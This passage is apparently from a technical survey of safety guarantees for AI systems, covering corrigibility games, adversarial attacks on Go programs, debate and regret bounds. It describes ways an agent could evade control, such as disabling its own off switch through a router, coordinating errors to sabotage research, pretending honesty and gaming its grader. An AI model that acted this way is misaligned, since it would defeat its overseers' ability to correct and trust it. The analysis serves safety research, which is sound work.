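If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then tell from the question that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of strategies does as well. So an assistant that shares the goal of a perfectly rational user still runs code without asking her half the time.

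Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. But if the human learns more without learning everything, the assistant's best strategy may be to ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, the best strategy is to run one type of code without asking.

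A better solution is for the assistant to report what it knows. In the file example, if the assistant says whether the code is legacy or modern, the average rises to 2 and always asking is optimal again. But the report has to be complete. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an assistant that always asks would almost never ask if it were allowed one more possible message. An agent that has read thousands of pages can't fit everything it knows into a short request for approval, so the result for complete reports would rarely apply to it.

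### Two agents and one supervisor

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two agents that can each choose between two actions or ask a human to choose. They call the game corrigible only if its single Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.)

In an example where each agent's best action does not depend on what the other does, a more reliable human makes the agents more willing to ask. But if the agents might be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends on the other player's, a more reliable human can make them ask less often, depending on their beliefs about which game they are in. Training supervisors better could therefore reduce oversight.

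Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. The defender has a reason to ask the human if it is unsure of the relevant payoffs and the human is perfectly reliable, but it gains nothing by asking a human who answers at random. These results require a known list of possible games and a human with a fixed strategy. A designer who adds a second agent can't rely on the theorem for one robot and has to calculate the equilibrium again. Dable-Heath and colleagues leave open whether agents that continue to learn could learn not to ask.

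### Rewarding deference directly

In the games discussed so far, the agent defers only when it expects deferring to give a better result. Nayebi's design rewards deference itself, using five scores with separate weights. Example weights are below.

| Score | Weight | Value in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | $\alpha_1=20$ | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
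| Switch access | $\alpha_2=15$ | 0 if the agent predicts no effect on whether the switch works, otherwise down to −1 |
| Truthfulness | $\alpha_3=10$ | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | $\alpha_4=4$ | 0 without side effects, otherwise down to −1 |
| Task | $\alpha_5=1$ | Between $-B$ and $B$ |

The agent maximises the weighted sum, so the weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a safety violation. Let $B=1$, and let $c_{\min}$, the mildest possible penalty for a side effect, be −1. If the agent waits instead of acting without approval, it gains 2 × 20 = 40 points for deference. At worst, it also loses 20 points for truthfulness, 4 for side effects and 2 on the task, which leaves a margin of 14. Telling the truth instead of lying and avoiding a side effect have margins of their own:

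$$\Delta_1=2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5=14,$$

$$\Delta_2=2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5=14,$$

$$\Delta_3=|c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5=2.$$

Nayebi's Theorem 1 covers a single round. If all three margins are positive, every optimal agent waits for approval, preserves access to the switch, tells the truth, avoids side effects, and only then pursues the task. This holds no matter how often the human errs or what each side knows, which is a major improvement on the off-switch game.

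It also makes the human responsible for the outcome. In the ±10 example, if the human is wrong 70% of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 7 = −1, so people would be better off without the robot. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant, meaning she stops every action she expects to be worse than a shutdown, and that a shutdown is not harmful on average.

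Two details matter in open-ended deployment. First, the switch-access score depends on the agent's predictions. If the stop command travels through a router and the agent doesn't know this, it could get approval to turn the router off, disable its own off switch, and still satisfy the theorem. Second, the weights depend on $c_{\min}$, the penalty for the mildest side effect. If $c_{\min}$ is 0.01 instead of 1, $\alpha_4$ must be more than 200 times $\alpha_5$. Nayebi suggests rounding the penalties or ignoring very small side effects to avoid this.

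### When the scores contain errors

Theorem 2 allows for learned scores and imperfect planning. The model error is the largest difference between the learned and true weighted sums in any possible history, meaning any record of what happens in the round. The control error is how far the agent's expected true score falls short of the best possible. Let ε be the control error plus four times the model error. A failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect, and

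$$\Pr(\text{failure})\leq\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_1}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_3}.$$

With the example weights, this is about 0.64ε. If both errors are 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the failure probability is at most 3.2%.

This guarantee weakens gradually, but it requires very accurate scores. The weights add up to 50, so if all five scores are off by the same amount in the same direction, each must be within 0.0002 of the truth to keep the model error within 0.01. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because the errors grow as fast as the margins.

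The learned scores must also be accurate in every history. Nayebi's abstract describes their error as mean-squared error, but a small average error isn't enough for the theorem. Suppose the learned deference score is +1 instead of −1 in one history out of a million. The mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but the model error is 40, so the bound is far above 1 and uninformative. An agent that optimises the learned score may seek out that history, as the cleaning robot did with the white wall. In open-ended deployment, nobody can test the scores on every history, so the bound must be justified another way, such as by computing the deference score directly from the agent's action instead of learning it.

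### From one round to many

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to $T$ rounds. Later rounds count less, by a factor of γ per round. Let $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$ be a limit on the size of the score in one round. Every margin must then exceed

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This threshold arises because the proof replaces one bad action with a good one and assumes that every later round could then go as badly as possible. The immediate gain therefore has to outweigh all the losses in those later rounds.

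With the example weights, $B_{\max}$ is 50 and the smallest margin is 2, so γ must be below 1/51. Other weights can't raise this limit much. The third margin is less than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$ because the three higher weights are each larger than $\alpha_4$. The condition therefore requires $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)<1$, or γ below 1/9. The first margin must also exceed the threshold, which requires a larger $\alpha_1$. That makes $B_{\max}$ more than five times $\varepsilon_0$ and lowers the limit to 1/11.

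The paper's proof gives a looser limit of 1/3 for these penalties because it doesn't account for how large the three higher weights must be. The paper suggests clipping the rewards for larger discounts. But clipping limits the immediate gain as well as the later losses, so it can't satisfy the condition when γ is 1/2 or more.

An agent with γ below 1/11 values a reward two rounds away at less than 1% of its full weight. Planning over hundreds of steps requires a γ close to 1, such as 0.99, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan that far ahead.

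The failure bound has a second problem:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\leq\varepsilon_\gamma\left(\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t},$$

where $\varepsilon_\gamma$ is the control error plus $4/(1-\gamma)$ times the model error. The last sum grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For γ = 0.1, just above the limit, five rounds give 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111. Any permitted discount makes the sum larger. The reason is that a failure in the fifth round lowers the agent's total score by only a ten-thousandth of its usual amount, so even a tiny control error leaves room for it.

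With the example weights and γ = 0.01, the margins are large enough, but the sum for five rounds is about 101 million. To guarantee a failure probability below 1%, $\varepsilon_\gamma$ would have to be below $10^{-10}$. Raising γ would shrink the sum but break the condition on the margins. The version Nayebi published in February 2026 keeps both the condition and the sum. The bound is zero for any number of rounds if the errors are exactly zero, but with any realistic error it guarantees nothing over a long deployment.

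The theorem's other two parts are no stronger. One describes loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ over $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For λ = 0.9, this upper bound is 92% over five rounds and 99.6% over a hundred. The other part guarantees a net benefit to people if the expected task score in every round is at least $B$. But $B$ is the highest possible score, and even then the formula allows no error.

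A designer can get more from Theorem 2 by having the agent optimise each round separately. If the error bounds hold after every possible history, the failure probability over $T$ rounds is at most $0.64\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, this is 0.64% over 1,000 rounds. An agent that optimises this way would look ahead only as far as its task score covers.

Even this version requires the agent to get approval for every action, because acting without it counts as a failure. A coding agent that makes a thousand changes would have to ask a thousand times, and the person answering may stop reading the requests. The agent would then still be corrigible, but it would no longer be guaranteed to provide a benefit, because that guarantee requires a vigilant human.

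Theorem 3 also assumes that every agent the system creates inherits the same five scores and weights. A company can enforce this for copies it launches itself, but not for another company's model that its agent delegates work to over the internet. If an attacker or an update changes the scores, the theorem no longer applies. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can check every altered agent over an unlimited horizon.

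## Testing guarantees against new and adapting players

An off-switch game has one agent and one person, with roughly the same goals. In open-ended deployment, a system also interacts with strangers, competitors and people looking for its weaknesses. Game theory offers one guarantee that holds against any opponent, but it covers fewer situations than people often assume.

### A guarantee against any single opponent

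Suppose a robot guards two storerooms and can watch only one each night. Room A holds goods worth 3 and room B holds goods worth 1. A thief picks a room and empties it if the robot is watching the other. If the robot watches A with probability 3/4, the thief takes 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average by going to A and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 by going to B, so no way of choosing between the rooms gets the thief more.

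This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value $V$:

$$\max_x\,\min_y\,u(x,y)\;=\;\min_y\,\max_x\,u(x,y)\;=\;V.$$

Here $u(x,y)$ is the first player's average payoff, and $x$ and $y$ are strategies that may randomise. A strategy $x$ that reaches the maximum on the left is an equilibrium strategy and secures at least $V$ against every opponent. For the robot, $V = -0.75$. The minimum is taken over every strategy a thief could use, so the guarantee holds against a new thief and against one who has watched the building for a year and knows the figure of 3/4.

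The theorem still fixes everything else about the game.

| Change | Robot's average loss per night | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A cleverer thief | At most 0.75 | Holds |
| Goods in room A rise from 3 to 4 | At most 1 | Weakens gradually |
| The thief can predict the robot's random choices | 1.5 | Void |
| Someone locks the robot out of room A | Up to 3 | Void |
| A third storeroom opens | Depends on what is in it | Void |

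Losing an action can badly hurt trained agents. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) lets an adversary remove some of an agent's actions in poker and other games. In variants of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, a targeted adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training.

An equilibrium strategy also doesn't take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. If a lazy thief always goes to room B, a robot that always watches B loses nothing, while the equilibrium robot still loses 0.75 a night. But once the thief notices, the robot that always watches B loses 3 a night. Its exploitability, meaning how much a best-responding opponent wins beyond the game's value, is 2.25, compared with zero for an equilibrium strategy.

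*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds on a compromise called a restricted response, which assumes that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays freely. A small change in $p$ can completely change the resulting strategy. If the prediction is "always B", the robot should keep its equilibrium strategy while $p$ is below 3/4 and watch only B when $p$ is above 3/4. A designer who lets an agent adapt to its opponents should therefore calculate how exploitable each new strategy is before the agent uses it.

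### Two players against one

Now suppose three players each show heads or tails, and the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. It is a Nash equilibrium for all three to choose at random. Each player then loses 2 with probability 1/4 and gains 1 with probability 1/2, so the average is −2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 = 0.

If the other two always match each other, a player who chooses at random is the odd one out half of the time and loses 1 per round on average. All three players are still following the rules. The equilibrium only meant that no player could gain by changing strategy alone, and here two changed together. They don't need to conspire, because two copies of the same program with the same random seed would match by accident.

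A weaker guarantee still holds. We can treat the other two players as a single opponent who controls both coins, which makes the game a two-player one again. Its value is −1, and choosing at random guarantees an average payoff of at least that much. A value calculated this way is the one to use for a deployed agent that may face a coalition, although in many games it is too low to be useful for planning.

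With more than two players, a player can lose by playing an equilibrium strategy even when nobody cooperates. "Everyone shows heads" and "everyone shows tails" are also equilibria of this game. If one player computes the heads equilibrium and the other two compute the tails equilibrium, the player showing heads loses 2 every round. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives this as a reason why equilibrium play may not be the best strategy in games with many players. Players can be sure that their separately computed equilibrium strategies will form an equilibrium together only in two-player zero-sum games.

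In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues published a near-equilibrium strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. Against any opponent, it loses at most about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, has no such guarantee, and its designers did not set out to find a Nash equilibrium.

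The usual algorithm for finding equilibria in poker, counterfactual regret minimisation, provably converges in two-player zero-sum games. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) notes that with three players the algorithm came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker, a tiny game, but not in Leduc hold'em. Agents built this way have still done well in three-player competitions. Those results are good evidence of how the agents do against the opponents who entered, but they don't limit how much two colluding players could take from them.

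### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go has two players, fixed rules and a zero-sum result, so an equilibrium strategy exists, but nobody has computed one. Programs such as KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, instead learn by playing against themselves, and they search ahead before each move. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. KataGo is also far stronger than any human in games without a handicap, so one might expect it to be hard to exploit.

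In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Amateurs easily beat this opponent, but human experts can learn its strategy and use it to beat KataGo.

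If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take turns with each colour, the value of the game is 0. An attacker that wins 97% of games earns 0.94 on average, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. This is only a lower bound, because a better attacker may exist. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play, against trained opponents. They won about 1 unit per round against an early version and 0.25 against later ones, which are also lower bounds. Solly clearly improved, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on exploitability, which a failed attack can't provide.

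Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the ring attack to its training. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, in case processing the board that way caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. "Visits" measure how much the program searches before each move.

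| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
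| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, and so did more search in some cases. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the second row fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But every defended program still lost often to at least one new attacker, and most of the attacks were variations on the ring. Humans can easily defend against these variations once they know the idea.

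Each defended program had learned to beat the old attacks. KataGo's developers eliminated its losses to the original attacker, but fine-tuning that attacker raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. A test against a fixed list of opponents is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform against an opponent who can practise against the finished version. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an agent that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions where it is weak.

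Later work has not settled the matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the measured success of the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 existing games, so they tested a fixed attack, and defences usually handle fixed attacks well.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports. In the deciding game, Shin had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin began that game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, and the two sides competed quietly for territory. The match therefore measures how large a head start KataGo can give, and has little bearing on its weakness to the ring attack.

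The minimax theorem applies to Go as it does to the storerooms, but KataGo doesn't meet the theorem's main assumption, that the player is using an equilibrium strategy. A claim that an AI system "plays the equilibrium" needs support from a proved upper limit on the system's exploitability. A high win rate doesn't establish that limit, even in a game with fixed rules.

### Driving rules that assume decent conduct

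A self-driving car shares the road with people who are neither its opponents nor its partners. A safety proof has to assume some limits on their behaviour, because a car that planned for the worst thing every nearby driver could do would never be able to drive. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed such limits under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

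For a car following another in the same lane, RSS requires a gap of at least

$$d=v_r\tau+\tfrac12 a\tau^2+\frac{(v_r+a\tau)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The rear car drives at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at the assumed maximum rate $b_{\max}$, while the rear car first accelerates at rate $a$ for its response time $\tau$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

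With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of 1 second, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ metres per second squared, the required gap is

$$20+1+60.5-25=56.5\text{ metres}.$$

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in a theorem prover and proves that cars following it do not collide in the direction of travel. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the theorem's structure as assume-guarantee, meaning that a car that follows the rules will not crash if the others keep within their limits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) states the promise for traffic as a whole, which would have no accidents if every car followed the rules.

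Suppose the front driver brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. The front car now stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the gap would have had to be 61.5 metres to be safe. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 6 metres per second. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops dead, the safe gap would have been 81.5 metres, and the rear car hits it at about 14 metres per second. The collision theorem no longer applies in either case, but we can use the same physics to show that the damage grows with the size of the violation. Harder braking by the rear car could prevent the collision. At 8 metres per second squared, it would stop in 51.25 metres, well within the original gap, even if the front car stopped dead.

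If another driver breaks the limits that RSS assumes, RSS still guarantees that the other driver is to blame, because the car kept its distance and responded properly. Krasowski and colleagues describe this as "legal" safety. It may satisfy a court or an insurer, but it doesn't protect the passengers. A company that advertises RSS as a proof of safety should say whether it means legal safety or the physical safety of passengers.

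Designers can make part of the guarantee hold regardless of how other drivers behave. If they set $b_{\max}$ to the hardest braking that tyres physically allow, instead of the hardest they consider reasonable, even a hostile driver cannot exceed it with the brakes alone. In the example, raising it from 8 to 10 adds only 5 metres to the gap. Nothing similar works for a driver who cuts in 10 metres ahead, because the gap is gone before the car can respond. Drivers may even cut in more often when gaps are larger.

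### Debate as a game that rewards the truth

AI debate tries to apply the minimax guarantee to alignment. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue over the answer to a question too hard for a person to judge directly, and rewarding whichever one convinces a human judge. The debate is a two-player zero-sum game, and its designers want honesty to be the winning strategy.

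Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a computation with about a million steps, and the other says the result is wrong. The first debater states the intermediate result halfway through, and the second picks the half that contains the error. After 20 such rounds, a single step remains, and a person can check it. An honest debater who knows every intermediate result can always find the wrong half, and so can win no matter how the other debater lies.

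*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that, with optimal play and cross-examination, a judge limited to short computations can correctly answer any question in the class NEXP. This class includes problems whose shortest known proofs are exponentially long. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Real debaters have limited computing power, which leads to the problem of obfuscated arguments. Let $x$ be the product of two huge prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime, splits the numbers below $x$ into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that $x$ is not prime, so one of the ten claims must be false, but finding it would require factoring $x$, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. An honest debater who guesses has a one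 in ten chance of picking the right interval, and a one in a million chance of being right six times in a row.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
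3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim. Each round checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier ones, and in the last round a human judgement replaces them. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong.

For the ten intervals, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about which claim is false.

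However, Bob can also spread doubt over a sound argument, so the theorem requires arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. A proof with six essential steps has a $\rho$ of 6. If four out of six studies support a drug and the conclusion needs a majority, overturning any one of the four undoes it, so $\rho$ is 4. In larger reviews with the same two-thirds support, $\rho$ stays at 4, while in proofs it grows with the number of essential steps.

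The main theorem has two halves, for arguments that go $d$ levels deep:

- If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her arguments are stable, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any Bob, however powerful.
- For every Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to $\Pr(\text{correct})/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$. He needs a circuit whose size grows as $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per step and $n$ the length of the question in bits, and each part of which may consult Alice.

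The second half doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument reduces usefulness but not safety. Unlike an equilibrium strategy from the minimax theorem, which works against every opponent, this Bob is built for one particular Alice. If an update changes Alice, the old Bob's guarantee no longer holds and a new Bob has to be found.

With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or 0.0039. An Alice who is right 80% of the time earns at most $0.0031+\eta$, so distinguishing the two requires $\eta$ below 0.0008. For $\eta=0.0004$ and six subclaims per step, ignoring constants, the formula gives a circuit of about $9\times10^{13}\,n$ parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is fair as complexity theory but not as an estimate of the computation needed in practice. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the true answers,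 so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train one.

A second theorem covers what happens if training succeeds. In the same example, it guarantees answers that are correct more than 95% of the time only if training ends within 0.00004 of an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. Alice's arguments must also be stable and within her knowledge on all but 0.004% of questions. After years of self-play, KataGo was at least 0.94 from equilibrium on the same scale from −1 to 1.

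The 95% is Alice's average accuracy over a fixed distribution of questions. If that distribution shifts by a total variation distance of 0.01, the guarantee falls only to 94%. But a user who can choose the questions may ask only those from the 5% that Alice gets wrong.

(The theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong, because of how it defined stability. The version of July 2026 corrects it, so a reviewer should check which one a safety argument cites.)

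### What the debate safety case assumes

Buhl and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch how a company could use debate to argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its work. The agent runs for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims: training reached an approximate equilibrium, the equilibrium is mostly honest, the error rate stays low in deployment, and the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. These claims depend on several assumptions.

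| Assumption | What could go wrong | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The models explore fully in training | A model avoids good strategies so that training won't reinforce them | No reliable method for ruling this out |
| No obfuscated arguments | A false argument wins because nobody can find the flaw | Theorems for stable arguments; unclear how many real arguments are stable |
| Good human input | Judges share a bias, or the model that imitates them does | Needs much more work |
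| Training continues in deployment | Behaviour drifts, or the model only pretended to be honest | Depends on frequent updates |
| Low stakes | A few errors are enough for a disaster | Argued for this one setting |

Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and experiments don't yet make up for that weakness. Debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not reliably otherwise. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was little or no better than a single AI judge at spotting sabotaged research.

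Under the low-stakes assumption, a low error rate limits sabotage much less if the agent can coordinate its errors. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage would take 30 bad actions. The expected number of errors per run is 10. If errors occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But a scheming agent could make 30 errors in one run out of three and none in the others, without raising the average. The error rate alone therefore guarantees only that the chance of sabotage per run is at most a third. To justify a tighter limit, the company has to show that the agent can't coordinate its errors, either within a run or across runs. Buhl and colleagues include the resets partly for this reason, and they note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, like the two coin players with the same seed.

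The fourth claim fails by definition where a single action could be disastrous, as with an agent that controls a power grid. Continued training doesn't solve this, because the correction would come after the damage.

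## Using bounds that need no model of the world

The robot that guarded two storerooms had to know what each room held. Other guarantees don't require such knowledge because they only limit how much worse a system does than a point of comparison, such as the best of ten fixed rules or a trusted person. These bounds are attractive for open-ended deployment because a change in the world often affects both the system and the point of comparison. But a bound is worthless if the point of comparison is poor, and each bound still depends on some assumption about the world, such as honest feedback or a limit on the size of a single loss.

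### Regret against any sequence

Suppose a delivery robot has ten route planners. After each trip, the operator works out how late the robot would have been with each planner, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows how traffic in the building behaves, and someone may be arranging it to delay the robot. The Hedge algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every planner a weight of 1.
2. Before each trip, draw a planner at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
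3. After the trip, multiply each planner's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that planner's loss and $\eta$ is a fixed learning rate.

Koolen, in *Machine Learning Theory. Lecture 7*, proves a bound on the regret compared with the best single option. The total weight starts at $N$, the number of options, and never falls below the best option's own weight, $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is that option's total loss. In each round, the learner's expected loss is at most the drop in the logarithm of the total weight, divided by $\eta$, plus $\eta/8$. Adding up $T$ rounds gives a regret of at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta T/8$, and the best choice of $\eta$ turns this into

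$$\text{regret}\leq\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With 10 planners and 10,000 trips, $\eta$ is 0.043 and the regret is at most 107, or 0.011 per trip. Koolen also shows that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

The adversary may know the weights when it sets the losses, so the guarantee holds even when the rules change or a new player arrives. As with the storerooms, the guarantee depends on a random draw that the adversary can't predict.

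It also needs a loss for every planner, including the nine the robot did not use. If the operator sees only the delay that happened, a related algorithm called EXP3 has an average regret of at most $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$, or 679, against losses fixed in advance.

The limit on losses matters most. If a disaster counts as a loss of 10,000 and everything else as at most 1, the bound grows by a factor of 10,000, to about 1.07 million. That allows 107 disasters in 10,000 trips, so Hedge gives no protection against a single fatal loss.

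An operator can also have low regret and still do badly if every option is poor. In a changing building, each planner may work only briefly, but the operator can treat schedules as options, such as "planner 3 for 2,000 trips, then planner 7". There are about $e^{101}$ schedules with up to ten switches. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so regret against the best schedule is at most 712, or 0.07 per trip. No similar method helps after a fall into a pit, when regret stops growing even though the outcome is bad, as it did behind the wrong door.

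### Retraining when single mistakes are cheap

A developer can't list every way a language model might behave and give each a weight, but can keep retraining the model on the situations it meets. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, argues that this makes a promise much like a regret bound when no small number of decisions matters much. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change the outcome and $k$ the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect. Over $T$ decisions, the aim is a total value within

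$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned model would achieve. When the inputs change, the model may behave badly for a while, but retraining eventually corrects it and the total damage stays small.

Suppose each decision is worth at most 1 and retraining takes 1,000 decisions. Ignoring constants, the permitted loss over a million decisions is a million, the most that could be lost. Over 100 million decisions it is 10 million, or 10% of the maximum. A developer who can retrain in 100 decisions reaches the same 10% after a million decisions.

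Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, provably has a bound of this form only when the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and the loss functions of neural networks aren't. Christiano expects, but has not proved, that neural networks behave similarly in training, and he finds the experiments he knows of consistent with that.

Even with a proof, the argument would need an objective that scores decisions correctly. The late o3 checkpoints that sided with their grader would get good scores from it, so retraining on those scores would not correct them. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its training or seize resources before the next update. Christiano concedes that low stakes can still be dangerous, since a situation could deteriorate through many small steps that people do not understand.

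### Prediction intervals that hold for any predictor

Conformal prediction puts a range around a prediction so that the range contains the true answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Suppose the robot predicts its arrival time and the operator has recorded the errors on 99 earlier trips. If the 90th smallest error is 4 minutes, the robot announces its predicted time plus or minus 4 minutes.

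If the 100 trips are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability at least 90%. The proof doesn't depend on how good the predictor is. But the 90% is an average over all trips. If a tenth of the trips happen at night, the guarantee would still hold with 95% coverage by day and 45% at night.

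The guarantee weakens gradually when the new trip comes from a different distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, so a shift of 0.02 leaves at least 88%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow every past point to come from a different distribution, and give point $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The loss of coverage is then at most

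$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with point $i$ and the new point swapped.

Suppose trips are independent and the building changes steadily, so that the distance between the trip $j$ places back and the upcoming trip is $0.001j$. With 500 past trips weighted equally, the bound guarantees only 48% coverage, against a target of 90%. Weights of $0.95^j$, which favour recent trips, raise the guarantee to above 86%, though the interval then depends mostly on a few dozen trips. The designer has to fix the weights without looking at the data. On records of electricity use in Australia, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it.

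Another version of the bound, also proven, depends only on how the distribution of prediction errors changes. If someone repaints every corridor, the camera images may look nothing like the old ones, but the coverage guarantee still holds if the errors keep the same distribution.

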